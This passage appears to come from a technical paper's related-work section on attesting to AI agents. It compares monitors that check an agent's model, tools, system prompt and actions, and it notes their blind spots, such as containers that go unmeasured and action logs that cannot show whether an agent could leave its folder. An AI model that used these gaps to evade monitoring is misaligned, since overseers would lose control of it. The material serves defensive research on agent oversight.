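*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent more directly. Just before the model runs, a monitor compares the model, its approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with values recorded at setup, and stops the run if any differ. This would detect a replaced file tool but not a new folder in the container, because ATI doesn't measure containers or the host. The checks run in a single process of a simulation and produce no signed report. *ATI* explains that a signature would add nothing there because no separate, untrusted party makes the measurement.

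*Attestation is All You Need* applies attestation to agents' conduct instead of their software. Its system, AEGIS, attests to whether the observed actions of an agent on a shared research computer comply with limits derived from the job it is permitted to do. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) similarly combines the IETF's architecture with records of agents' actions. Such evidence can show that an agent opened a forbidden file, but it can't show that an agent that has so far stayed in its folder is unable to leave it.

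*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verified hardware isn't enough and calls for "capability attestation", which would also cover what an agent can do. For Alice's laptop, a company could approximate this with a small monitor running as root. Measured boot and IMA would give evidence that the kernel and the monitor were the approved versions. The monitor would then list the harness's current mounts and restrictions in a report that includes the verifier's nonce and is signed with a key the model's commands couldn't use. The company would still have to trust the monitor's code, but it wouldn't have to rely on the model or the harness for the list.
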